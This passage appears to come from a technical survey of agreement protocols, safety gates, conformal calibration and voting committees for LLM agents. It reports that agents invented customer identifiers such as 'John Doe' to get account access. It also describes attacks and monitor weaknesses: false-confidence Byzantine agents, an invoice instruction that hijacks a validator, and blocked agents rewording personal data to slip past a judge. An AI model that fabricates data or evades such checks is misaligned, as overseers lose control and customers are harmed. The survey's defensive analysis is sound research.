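The layout of the network still mattered. When the agents formed nine close groups of four, with few links between groups, and had no messages, GPT-5.6 Sol reached agreement in none of 30 games, compared with 129 of 150 under the other conditions. Jones and colleagues attribute its success to giving up its own preference sooner and following the majority of its neighbours more closely. An attacker who controlled most of an agent's neighbours might be able to exploit this, but the game had no adversaries, and either colour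 was acceptable.

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested frontier models only in two-player games, leaving them out of the games for larger teams because of the cost. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint outcome in five of the seven kinds of game. GPT-5.6 Luna did well in four kinds but scored only 0.47 to 0.60 out of 1 in the rest, including one in which both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

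None of these experiments gave the agents an external condition that their choice had to satisfy.

### When an answer counts as stable

Models that read one another's reasoning often change their answers, so a majority in one round may be gone in the next. In an example from *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), three models first answer a mathematics problem with 17, 17 and 13. The correct answer is 13, so a system that stopped at the first majority would have returned the wrong answer. After the models exchange reasoning, their answers are 13, 17 and 13.

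Their protocol, Aegean, leaves the reasoning to the models and the rounds to software:

1. A leader collects answers, with the reasoning behind them, from a majority of the agents and sends the collection to everyone.
2. Each model reads it and gives a revised answer.
3. An answer becomes the candidate if at least *α* agents give it in the same round.
4. The leader returns the candidate once it has kept this support for *β* rounds in a row. If another answer takes over, the count starts again at one.

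With *α* = 2 and *β* = 2, the answer 17 becomes the candidate in the first round and 13 replaces it in the second. If 13 still has two supporters in the third round, the leader returns 13.

The second round of support raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 85% with *β* = 1 to about 98% with *β* = 2. Higher values took longer and gave no further improvement. Ruan and colleagues also compared Aegean with a system that runs a fixed number of rounds and waits for every model in each round. Aegean was 1.2 to 20 times faster, and its accuracy was at most 2.5 percentage points lower.

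A stable answer can still be wrong. The proof that Aegean's answers don't get worse assumes that a model shown several solutions always produces one at least as good as the best of them. The paper's test only partly supports this assumption. On AIME, a set of competition problems, the small model Llama 3.1-8B improved from 3% to 54.4% after reading solutions by the stronger DeepSeek-R1. But 70% of those solutions were correct, so under the assumption it should have reached at least 70%.

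Aegean also tolerates only agents that stop responding, not agents that send false messages. It may return several answers over time, provided that later ones are no worse, but a bank that has already paid the first batch can't use a later answer. The payment agents could still use the stability test while they draft. They would discuss the batch until the same version had held for two rounds, and the leader would then put that version to a vote. The software would treat every signed vote as final, even if the model later produced a different answer.

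### Six faulty agents out of seven

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a method that reaches the right answer when six of seven agents (85.7%) are Byzantine. The classical bound allows fewer than a third of agents to be Byzantine. The two results are compatible because "Byzantine" and "success" have different meanings in each.

The method, CP-WBFT, weights answers by confidence. It either asks each model how confident it is or estimates this from the model's internal activations with a small trained classifier, called a probe. Each agent first adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour's confidence is higher. The group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence, however few agents support it. In the paper's example, six agents answer 18 with a confidence of 0.005 each, and the seventh answers 6 with a confidence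 of 0.656. The group chooses 6, which is correct.

The six faulty agents are weaker models that get the question wrong but follow the protocol, and the probe correctly gives them low confidence. The classical bound applies to participants that may do anything, including lie about their confidence. If just one of the six had reported a confidence of 1.0 for the answer 18, it would have exceeded 0.656 and could have led the whole group to adopt that answer.

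Success here means correctly answering ten questions per task, which Zheng and colleagues chose because strong models tend to get them right and weak ones wrong. It doesn't mean that the honest agents agree whatever the others do. The results also depend on where the confidence figures come from. The XSTest task checks whether a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones that look similar. When all the agents could communicate with each other, the group got all ten XSTest questions right using confidence figures from the probe, but only three when the models stated their own confidence.

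Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested the false-confidence attack. They grouped four honest GPT-5.6 Sol agents with three adversaries that gave wrong answers and claimed a confidence of 1.0. Each honest agent, working alone, had solved every problem in a set of competition mathematics problems. In the group, under CP-WBFT, most of the honest agents ended up with the right answer on only 10% of the problems.

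Lee and colleagues propose that each agent instead score the answers it receives and ignore what the senders claim. The agent discards up to three answers that score below its own, then revises its answer using the rest. This raised the figure to 93.3%. Three of the seven agents were adversaries, which is also more than a third, but again the result is not a guarantee. The adversaries used only one kind of attack, and a strong model can check a mathematical answer for itself. The four honest agents would have scored 100% if they had ignored everyone else, so even the better method lowered their score slightly.

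### Leaving the protocol to code

Prompted agreement fails mostly because the models don't converge, and a protocol with a leader doesn't require them to converge. The leader proposes one batch, and each of the other agents only has to accept or refuse it. If five votes don't arrive in time, the software moves on to the next leader, and after several failures it can default to the empty batch.

Code also limits what a hijacked model can do. Suppose an invoice contains a hidden instruction that takes over one of the seven models. If the model holds the signing key, it can sign two different batches for the same position. If the surrounding software holds the key instead, the model can still approve a bad batch, but the software will refuse to sign a conflicting vote. An attacker who takes over the whole machine can bypass the software's check, so *f* still has to allow for validators compromised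 in this way.

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) builds a system along these lines for changes to cloud infrastructure, where the safety conditions are realistic. In one of the paper's examples, an agent tries to fix a database connection by opening the database to the whole internet. The agent has permission to edit firewall rules, so the usual access checks let the change through. The system's software selects a panel of different models and gives each a read-only copy of the relevant data. The models judge the change, and the software checks their signatures and applies the approval rule before anything runs.

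On He and Yu's own 500 scenarios, a single model approved 18.5% of the unsafe changes in the test portion, and the panel approved 0.3%. The median delay was between 1.45 and 4.12 seconds, depending on the level of risk. The approval rates exclude scenarios that they classed as ambiguous, which are probably the hardest. Because the comparison is between a panel and a single model, it doesn't show how much worse the same models would have done if they had run the vote themselves.

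A coded protocol can itself have faulty rules. Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, found such a fault in a protocol they had designed to certify language models' verdicts on factual claims. Of eight honest agents, five judged that the evidence for a claim was insufficient and three judged that it supported the claim. Two malicious agents voted with the three, tying the vote at five to five. The published tie-break rule favoured "support", and five votes were enough for a certificate, so the protocol certified the honest minority's verdict.

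Xu and colleagues fixed this with four lines of code that require a verdict to lead by at least one vote. A quorum of five was too small for ten validators because they could split into two groups of five. Five is the right quorum for seven validators with two faults, but ten validators need a quorum of seven, and neither side had that many votes.

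## Conditions judged by a trained classifier

The gate checks the privacy condition by comparing a classifier's score for each message with a threshold. The validators can run the same test and vote on the result, but a message that names a patient can still pass. Ray's theorem on enforceable rules doesn't cover such mistakes, so the finance office needs to know how often they happen.

### Misses and false blocks

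A *judge* is a model that estimates whether an action breaks a safety condition. Its mistakes are either *misses*, which let violating actions through, or *false blocks*, which stop permitted ones. Ray measures the miss rate as the share of violating actions that pass, and the false-block rate as the share of permitted actions that the gate stops.

Suppose the agents write 10,000 messages a month and 100 of them contain personal data. With a miss rate of 5% and a false-block rate of 20%, the gate stops 95 of those 100 messages and 1,980 of the other 9,900. Although both rates look tolerable, fewer than one in twenty of the messages it stops contain personal data.

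Lowering the threshold reduces misses and increases false blocks. Ray tested the theory on an artificial judge whose scores follow two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The curve for permitted actions is centred on 0 and the one for violations on 2.5. The best available combinations follow from the shape of the curves:

| Miss rate | Lowest possible false-block rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
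| 5% | 20% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 0.25% | 62% |

These pairs lie on the judge's *frontier*, which gives the lowest possible false-block rate for each miss rate. A worse judge's curves overlap more, so its frontier is higher.

### Why a cleverer rule doesn't help

The finance office might hope to improve on the frontier by processing the scores in a more sophisticated way. A result by Neyman and Pearson from 1933 rules this out. To see why, take a judge that gives only three grades:

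| Grade | Share of violating messages | Share of permitted messages |
|---|---|---|
| high | 70% | 5% |
| medium | 25% | 15% |
| low | 5% | 80% |

Blocking the "high" messages catches 14 percentage points of the violations for every percentage point of permitted messages blocked. The ratio is about 1.7 for "medium" and 0.06 for "low". If the office wants a miss rate of 10%, the rule that blocks the fewest permitted messages is to block every "high" message and a random four-fifths of the "medium" ones. It catches 70% + 20% = 90% of the violations and blocks 5% + 12% = 17% of the permitted messages. Any other rule that catches 90% has to replace some of these catches with others that require blocking at least as many permitted messages, so it can't block fewer in total.

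The same argument works for a score with many values. The best rule blocks the values with the highest ratio first, which is the same as setting a threshold on the score if the ratio always rises with the score. A wrapper that rescales the score or feeds it to another model can therefore do no better than the frontier.

More information can lower the frontier if the judge uses it. For example, "Refund Okafor" is harmless if Okafor is a company, and the customer file would show whether it is. Ray tested whether judges use extra information with 123 pairs of identical tool calls, where the only difference was whether the instruction came from the user or from untrusted text. A judge that sees only the call can do no better than guess. When also shown the source of the instruction, a model with 7 billion parameters ranked the unauthorised call as riskier in 96.7% of pairs, counting ties as half.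 A model with 3 billion scored 56.1%, and one with half a billion scored 50%, the same as guessing.

### Small errors over many messages

Suppose a batch contains 20 messages that all break the privacy condition, and the judge misses each with probability 5%, independently of the others. The chance that it catches all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one miss is about 64%. In general, the chance of at least one miss in *H* violating steps is 1 − (1 − *β*)^*H*, where *β* is the miss rate. If each step has only a one-in-ten chance of being a violation, the chance of at least one miss in 20 steps falls to about 10%.

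The errors may not be independent, because a judge that misses one mention of physiotherapy may miss the next one too. The earlier rule for combining probabilistic guarantees, the *union bound*, still holds, so the total risk is at most the sum of the risks at each step. A miss rate of 5%/20 = 0.25% is therefore low enough to keep the risk over 20 steps within 5%. If the errors were independent, the miss rate could be only slightly higher, at 0.256%. At a miss rate of 0.25%, Ray's artificial judge blocks 62% of permitted messages.

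Because one flagged message blocks the whole batch, false blocks also become more likely as batches grow. If errors are independent, a false-block rate of 20% per message would stop almost 99% of batches that contain 20 harmless messages, and even a rate of 1% would stop 18% of them. A more practical gate would hold back only the flagged payments and let the agents propose the rest as a new batch.

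(In Ray's terms, each message is one step. The payment agents propose 20 steps at once, but most agents propose them one after another.)

### Choosing the threshold from examples

The miss rates of a real judge are unknown, so somebody has to set the threshold from labelled examples. *Conformal risk control* is a method for doing this that works with any judge and makes no assumption about the shape of its score distribution. For the privacy condition, it goes as follows:

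1. The finance office collects *n* messages that people have identified as containing personal data. The classifier must not have been trained on them.
2. The classifier scores all of them.
3. The office picks a target miss rate *α* and computes *k*, which is (*n* + 1) × *α* rounded down.
4. The threshold is the *k*-th lowest of the *n* scores. The gate blocks every message that scores at least this much.
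5. If *k* is 0, the gate has to block everything.

With 99 violating messages and a target of 5%, *k* is 5, so the fifth-lowest score becomes the threshold.

The method assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that the next violating message is as likely as any of the 99 examples to hold any given rank by score. The gate misses this message only if it scores below the fifth-lowest example, which would put it among the five lowest of the 100 messages. The chance of that is at most 5 in 100.

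The chance that the next violation scores lower than all *n* violating examples is 1/(*n* + 1), so the office can't meet a target below this figure without blocking everything. A target of 5% requires at least 19 violating examples, 1% requires 99, and the 0.25% needed for 20 steps requires 399.

The guarantee holds even if the judge's scores are random, but a poor judge blocks more calls. On Ray's set of 60 tool calls, with a target of 10%, the smallest model blocked all the permitted calls, the 3-billion-parameter model blocked 58% of them on average, and the 7-billion-parameter model blocked 3%. The certificate alone therefore doesn't show whether a gate is usable.

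Ray also describes a way to avoid dividing the risk by 20. The office can treat a whole batch as one example, and count it as a failure if the gate misses any violation in it. A 5% target then requires only 19 labelled batches. However, the guarantee then requires future batches as a whole to resemble the labelled ones, including in how many violations they contain. If most of the labelled batches are harmless, the guarantee relies partly on violations staying rare.

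### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is an average over all the sets of examples that the office might have collected, so any one set may be misleading. As *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains, a stronger version keeps the risk below the target for all but a chosen fraction of possible sets, though it typically needs more data. If the office uses the lowest of 399 scores as its threshold, there is a 37% chance that the true miss rate is above 0.25%. To be 95% sure that it isn't, the office would need 1,197 violating examples.

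Certificates also differ in which rate they limit. *CORA* (2026), a system for agents that operate mobile phones, limits harmful actions that get carried out, as a share of all proposed actions. In the month with 100 violations among 10,000 messages, a gate that blocks nothing keeps this share at 1%, although its miss rate is 100%. For a condition that agents rarely break, a limit on the miss rate is much stricter than one on this share.

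A related problem arises when one limit covers several parts of an action. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, studied attacks that change individual fields of a tool call, such as the recipient of a payment. Fields that determine where an action goes made up about 12% of the fields in their data, so a 1% limit on the average violation rate could allow violations in about 8% of them. In one test, the overall violation rate was 2.9%, well below the 10% limit, yet every attacked field of this kind got through.

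One proposal is to set a separate threshold for each type of field, but each type then needs enough calibration examples of its own. At most 22 examples were available for fields containing passwords or other credentials, too few to certify a limit of 1%, so the rarest types had to be pooled.

Exchangeability can also fail when the data changes, for example if the company starts selling in a country where personal data looks different. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) calibrated thresholds for language-model answers on one dataset and used them on another. The error rate among the answers that passed exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. Adjusting the threshold after each result did not fix this at any of the seven step sizes tested, though it helped when the data changed gradually. These cases were difficult because the models' error rates were above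 the target before any filtering. Adjusting the threshold also requires someone to find out soon after each payment whether its message contained personal data.

Calibration on ordinary messages doesn't hold against someone who words a message to get a low score. Ray shows that if such rewording can add at most *η* to the miss rate at any threshold, a gate calibrated to a risk of *δ* over *H* steps has a risk of at most *δ* + *Hη*. Ray also shows that calibrating each step to *δ*/*H* − *η* restores the original limit of *δ*, provided that someone has verified an *η* smaller than *δ*/*H*.

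### Twenty-three judges on one dataset

Ray tested 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, the benchmark with planted instructions, counting the 97 from users as permitted and the 35 from attackers as violations. Ray set each threshold on half of the data and tested it on the other half, repeating this with 500 different splits.

At a target of 5%, every judge's threshold blocked everything. Even a perfect judge would have had to block everything, because the method needs at least 19 violations for this target and half of the 35 is only 17 or 18. Ray gives the same explanation.

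At a target of 10%, the threshold is the lowest score among the 17 or 18 violations. Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google that Ray used as the reference, then missed 1% of the violations and blocked 78% of the permitted instructions. A single harmless-looking attack can push the threshold this low, and some of the attackers' instructions do look harmless because the judges saw only the text, not its source. With more examples and more context, the judges might block far fewer permitted instructions. At a target of 20%, Gemma missed 13.8% of the violations, but the uncertainty was large enough that the true rate could have been above 20%.

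Larger models weren't consistently better at ranking violations above permitted instructions, and no judge was clearly better than Gemma. But the dataset was too small to show that any two judges were equally good. The experiment is mainly evidence of how much labelled data a certificate needs, and gives little indication of how well the best available judge could perform.

### When blocking changes the next proposal

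In a separate experiment, Ray put judges in front of a working agent that ran on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The agent went through 949 AgentDojo tasks under each condition while exposed to planted text meant to mislead it. The gate dropped every tool call that scored at or above a fixed threshold. Ray picked these thresholds without conformal calibration, so none of the gates had a certificate.

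| Gate | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The smaller judge blocked 78% of all calls and cut the number of successful attacks from 45 to 4. (The match with Gemma's 78% above is a coincidence, since this figure covers all calls and comes from a different judge.) Much of the reduction came from blocking so many calls. If each attack had needed one call and the agent had never retried, random blocking at the same rate in each group of tasks would have left about 14 successful attacks. Across all tasks, the effect of the 7-billion-parameter judge was too small to distinguish from chance.

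More than half of the runs were office tasks in which no attack succeeded, even without a gate. The smaller judge still blocked 85% of the calls in those runs and reduced task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%.

The offline scores were a poor guide to these results. On the instructions from AgentDojo's workplace-chat tasks, Gemma ranked a violation above a permitted instruction in 84% of pairs, and the smallest of the three judges did so in only 44%. In the live chat tasks, the smallest judge reduced successful attacks from 25 to 3 out of 105, while Gemma made no detectable difference. This is partly because Gemma had much higher thresholds and blocked at most 3% of the calls. The offline chat data also contained only five violations.

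Offline scores don't capture how the agent reacts to being blocked, and better data wouldn't fix this. Ray reran 389 tasks in matched pairs, with and without the 3-billion-parameter judge. In 34 pairs the attack succeeded only without the judge, and in 5 it succeeded only with the judge. After a refusal, the agent had sometimes taken a different route that led it into an attack. With the 7-billion-parameter judge, the counts were 29 and 22.

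Ray proves that no amount of data from runs without a gate can reveal such effects. For example, two groups of payment agents might both sometimes include personal data in their first message. If that message goes through, the second is always harmless, so the two groups' records look identical when nothing is blocked. If the judge gives every message the same score, a gate that must catch every harmful message has to block the first one. One group then always sends a harmless message, which the gate can allow. The other sometimes tries again with different personal data, so the gate has to block its second message too, even when it is harmless. The gate therefore blocks more harmless messages from the second group.

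Keeping a record of what the gate has blocked also helps. In a small model with one retry, Ray gave every retry the same score, although it was 60% likely to be a violation if the blocked proposal had a high score and 2% likely if it had a low one. At a 5% risk for the whole run, the best rule with memory wrongly blocked an average of 0.55 permitted proposals per run. The best rule that used only the current score and the step number blocked 0.86, and the best fixed threshold blocked 1.14.

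A conformal certificate can still hold when agents receive feedback, because the union bound allows for steps that depend on one another. But the violations that agents propose after a refusal must resemble the calibration examples. After "refund for Mrs Okafor's physiotherapy" is refused, an agent may try "physio refund, Mrs O.", which could well score lower than any example in the finance office's collection.

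The office could collect examples while the gate is running, but the new threshold would change the agents' behaviour again. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) addresses this problem for planning around other moving agents. It recalibrates after each change and adds a safety margin for the next one. The margin depends on a known limit to how strongly the other agents can react. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies a similar idea to groups of agents. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) instead reweights the old examples to match the new behaviour. For agents that write free text, the difficulty would be finding a credible limit on how much their wording changes after a refusal.

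### Safe actions and finished tasks

Agents can fail at most tasks even when the monitor has a low miss rate. In the experiment that Dantas and colleagues describe in their survey, the monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet few tasks ended both safely and correctly. The survey attributes this to the detours agents took after being blocked, but the original study supports a different explanation.

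*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models on airline and retail tasks from τ-bench. In one condition, the agent's tool calls took effect immediately. In another, the same model first planned each step and then checked every proposed action against the company's rules. The agent could revise a rejected action up to three times. A task counted as safe only if the agent broke no rule at any point.

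| Model and tasks | Completed, no check | Completed safely, no check | Completed, with check | Completed safely, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Safe completion was below 5% without any check, so blocking can't have caused the low rate. The checks raised safe completion slightly in three of the four settings. The 94% figure is the best result, for GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks.

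The agents' most common violation was making up customer details. In one unchecked run, a customer declined to identify himself, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the system gave the agent access to an account. In the retail tasks, GPT-OSS-20B invented or misused identifiers in 93.7% of runs. The checking model was unlikely to stop this, because its instructions were to approve every tool that searches for a customer's identity. It could block 94% of the actions it recognised as violations and still leave almost every task unsafe.

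Sah and colleagues also report that in nearly 85% of interventions, the agent failed to find a safe alternative to the refused action. Both models are small by current standards, and stronger ones may recover more often. The checks also made the models process 2 to 2.8 times as much text.

Sah and colleagues suggest adding a program that rejects any identifier the agent did not get from an earlier tool result. They did not test it. As proposed, it would also reject an account number that the customer had typed, so the rule would have to accept the customer's messages as a source. A program can check both sources exactly, without a judge, but it can't tell whether the customer typed somebody else's number.

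## Committees of models that vote on safety

A single privacy classifier misses some violations, so the finance office might ask each of the seven validators to read the payment messages with a language model and vote on whether any contain personal data. Ding (2026) notes in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that companies increasingly use language models to evaluate AI systems, often in panels. A panel can improve on its members only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

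### What votes can't establish

He and Yu speak of an *honest quorum problem* when enough correct validators to form a quorum approve an action that is in fact unsafe. The protocol can't detect this, because every validator has followed it. ("Unsafe" refers here to what the messages actually contain, not to a classifier's score.)

Suppose a batch includes the message "Refund Okafor" and all seven validators approve the batch. If Okafor is a company, the message is harmless. But Okafor may be a patient whom all seven models mistook for a company. The votes and signatures are the same in both cases, so a rule based only on them must accept the batch in both cases or reject it in both.

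He and Yu extend this to every rule based on votes alone, including weighted votes and unanimity. Any such rule that can accept a batch must do so for some set of votes, and validators that were all wrong could have cast the same votes. So no such rule can guarantee safety without an assumption about how often validators err together. Votes can still be good evidence if validators approve safe batches much more often than unsafe ones, but checking whether they do requires more than the votes.

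The missing assurance has to come from outside the vote. He and Yu list four possible sources:

- a program that decides exactly whether an action is valid, such as the code for the cap
- a trusted verifier, for example a privacy officer who reads every message
- evidence that settles the question independently of the validators' opinions, such as an official record showing that Okafor is a company
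- a limit on how many correct validators will wrongly approve the same unsafe action.

A committee of models is mainly useful when the office doesn't have an exact program or a reliable privacy officer for every message, and the evidence is incomplete. The committee's guarantee then depends on the limit on wrong approvals.

### How many mistakes a quorum can absorb

Let *e* be the largest number of correct validators that wrongly approve any one unsafe batch. Let *u* be the largest number of correct validators that give no usable approval to a permitted batch, because they refuse it, abstain or answer too late. He and Yu derive three conditions for the quorum *q*:

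- **Safety:** An unsafe batch can get *f* votes from the faulty validators and *e* from correct ones. It falls short of a quorum if *q* ≥ *f* + *e* + 1.
- **Agreement:** Any two certificates must share a correct validator, as in other Byzantine protocols, so 2*q* − *n* ≥ *f* + 1.
- **Progress:** The faulty validators may stay silent, so a permitted batch can count on only *n* − *f* − *u* votes. It gets its certificate if *q* ≤ *n* − *f* − *u*.

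The agreement condition doesn't involve *e*, because a correct validator that misjudges a batch still doesn't sign a conflicting one. Tolerating mistaken validators therefore takes a smaller committee than tolerating the same number of faulty ones. A committee of seven can tolerate one faulty validator, two wrong approvals and one missing approval. If the two mistaken validators counted as faulty, the usual formula would require 3 × 3 + 1 = 10 validators.

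The table gives every quorum that can work for seven validators, with the largest *e* and *u* it can absorb.

| Faulty validators (*f*) | Quorum (*q*) | Wrong approvals (*e*) | Missing approvals (*u*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 0 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 0 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 0 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

For a given *f*, raising the quorum by one lets the committee absorb one more wrong approval but one fewer missing approval.

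The payment agents have seven validators and allow for two to be faulty, so *q* must be 5 and *u* must be 0. All five correct validators therefore have to approve every permitted batch. Programs that check the cap will approve them all, but language models that judge privacy will wrongly refuse some. If each correct validator independently refuses 10% of permitted batches, at least one of the five will refuse in 41% of cases, and the two faulty validators can then block the batch by staying silent. If no validator is faulty and all seven have that error rate, 2.6% of permitted batches fail. The company would need nine validators to tolerate one wrong refusal as well as two faults.

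He and Yu analyze two committees of seven with *f* = 1. The first consists of seven copies of the same model with the same prompt, and they assume *e* = 5 and *u* = 2. Safety then requires all seven votes, but progress allows a quorum of at most four, so no quorum works. The second has validators from three model families, with varied prompts and information sources, and they assume *e* = 2 and *u* = 1. Safety then requires a quorum of at least four, agreement requires at least five, and progress allows at most five, so the committee works only with *q* = 5.

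These figures from He and Yu are hypothetical. They illustrate the calculation for an imagined set of 1,000 changes to cloud permissions, so they aren't evidence that a mixed committee has a lower *e*. The paper explains how to measure *e* and *u* but reports no measurements. It is a preprint, and both authors belong to OpenKedge.io, which has related systems for approving the actions of AI agents. The threshold arithmetic is easy to check and doesn't depend on any of this, but it isn't known whether a real committee can meet the conditions.

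### Estimating the limits

No committee of models has a fixed maximum number of mistakes, so *e* and *u* are limits that hold with a stated probability. In the example, each limit has a 5% chance of failing, so both hold with probability at least 90%.

The 5% can be the risk for one particular batch or the risk that the limit fails for any batch in a whole class of work, which is much harder to keep low. According to He and Yu, an average over ordinary work gives little protection if an attacker can study the committee and choose a batch that misleads it. Even against ordinary mistakes, a committee that certifies 5% of unsafe batches is no better than a single judge that misses 5% of them.

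To estimate *e*, the finance office would show the committee messages known to contain personal data and count the wrong approvals for each. To be 95% confident that at most 5% of such messages would get wrong approvals from more than two correct validators, the office needs at least 59 examples, none with more than two wrong approvals. Lowering the 5% to 0.1% takes about 3,000 examples. He and Yu recommend repeating the measurement about every 30 days and whenever a model, an information source or a tool changes. A provider that updates its model without notice can therefore invalidate the estimate.

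The office has to count how many validators are wrong at once on each message, because testing them one by one or in pairs isn't enough to determine how often they all fail together. Suppose three validators each misjudge four of eight difficult messages, and every pair has two mistakes in common. All three may be wrong together on two of the messages or on none, and the results for each validator and each pair would be the same either way.

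### What a shared cause does

Suppose all seven validators follow the protocol and each wrongly approves 10% of unsafe batches, independently of the others. The probability that five or more do so for the same batch is

21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9² + 7 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9 + 0.1⁷ ≈ 0.018%,

or about one unsafe batch in 5,700. With two faulty validators that approve everything, three mistakes among the other five are enough, and the probability rises to 0.86%.

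Suppose 2% of unsafe batches mislead all seven models at once, perhaps because a message uses a medical abbreviation that none of them recognises. The committee certifies all of these batches, so its error rate is at least 2%, more than 100 times the rate if their errors were independent. Each validator can still have an error rate of exactly 10%, so testing the models individually wouldn't reveal the difference. He and Yu call this minimum a floor, and adding validators with the same weakness doesn't lower it.

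The floor also limits how much evidence of safety unanimous approval can provide. If the whole committee approves at least 2% of unsafe batches, its approval can reduce the odds that a batch is unsafe by a factor of at most 50, whether the committee has seven such validators or 700.

### Measured errors

Software engineers faced the problem of correlated failures long before language models. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs to the same specification in the hope that the programs won't share faults. In 1986, Knight and Leveson published an experiment with 27 such programs and a million test inputs. The programs were individually very reliable, but several failed on the same input far more often than if their failures had been independent.

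Language models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. In a second dataset, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

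Fifteen models made similar mistakes in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). The models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all fifteen was right on 84.3% of questions, below the 90.5% of the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the votes.

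A company could let any single validator block a batch. This catches a violation whenever at least one of the seven detects it. But if each validator independently rejects 10% of permitted batches, 52% of permitted batches fail, and one faulty validator can block every batch. The company could instead pass disputed batches to a person, who would have to read about half of all permitted batches. This review wouldn't correct a mistake that all seven validators make.

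Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested voting on questions that the models couldn't check. They asked five open models each yes-or-no question 25 times and combined the 125 answers in five ways, including majority voting and giving more weight to confident answers. No method was consistently more accurate than a single answer.

On 35 very hard expert questions, single answers from the five models were right between 10% and 28% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The models usually chose the wrong answer, which a majority vote can't correct. Voting sometimes helped on easier questions. On a set of 100 factual questions, combining 25 answers from one model raised its accuracy from 74% to 80%, while another model's accuracy stayed at 61%. The question sets were small, so modest gains would have been hard to detect.

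The researchers also asked whether shared knowledge explains the agreement. They gave models 10,000 random strings of characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D after each one, with no right answer. Some pairs of models still agreed more often than their general preferences for particular letters could explain. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, one pair reached 0.35. Similar training may lead models to the same choice even when the input gives them no basis for choosing, as with a message too short to show whether "Okafor" is a person.

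Correlation also reduces the number of separate opinions that a committee provides. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the standard formula for the variance of a vote share. If *n* voters have error rate *p* and an average correlation of *r*, the variance is

*p*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*.

If the errors of *n* voters have a correlation of *r* with one another, the vote share is only as stable as one from *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent voters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.591 between the errors of different small models that estimated quantities. Thirty estimates were therefore equivalent to 30/(1 + 29 × 0.591), or about 1.65, independent ones. Possible mistakes in the answer key explained little of this correlation. But estimating a quantity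 is a different task from judging privacy, and larger models may behave differently.

### Does mixing providers help?

deVadoss and Artzt's advice to use dissimilar modules is sensible, but the measured benefit is modest and varies with the task.

In the set of 71 models, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer only about 2 percentage points more often than otherwise similar models from different companies. Accuracy made a bigger difference, as their estimates imply that two models one standard deviation above average in accuracy would agree on wrong answers about 14 points more often than two average models. In the larger set, a shared company added about 7 points and a shared architecture about 8. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found no detectable difference between models of the same family and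 those of different families.

These results measure how often models give the same wrong answer when several are possible. A vote to approve or refuse has only one wrong answer, so the relevant question is whether validators are wrong about the same batch. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) studied this kind of yes-or-no judgement by turning medical exam questions into statements that 12 models had to mark as true or false.

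They describe the errors with a simple model. Judge *j* gets a hidden score on each question,

*Z*ⱼ = √*ρ* *U* + √(1 − *ρ*) *ξ*ⱼ,

and is wrong if the score falls below a cut-off. *U* is common to all the judges and stands for how easy the question is for them as a group. *ξ*ⱼ belongs to one judge alone. Both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correlation *ρ* is 0 if the judges err independently and 1 if they depend entirely on the common part. A version with a separate correlation for each pair of judges closely matched how often several of the 12 models were wrong at once.

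The correlation was about 0.7 to 0.8 within a model family and 0.4 to 0.5 between families. The table applies the middle of each range to seven judges with an error rate of 10%, and gives the probability that at least five are wrong together. (These probabilities are calculated from the formula. Turkmen and colleagues did not measure them.)

| Judges | Correlation (*ρ*) | Five or more of seven wrong |
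|---|---|---|
| independent | 0 | 0.018% |
| from different families | 0.45 | 2.0% |
| from one family | 0.75 | 5.2% |

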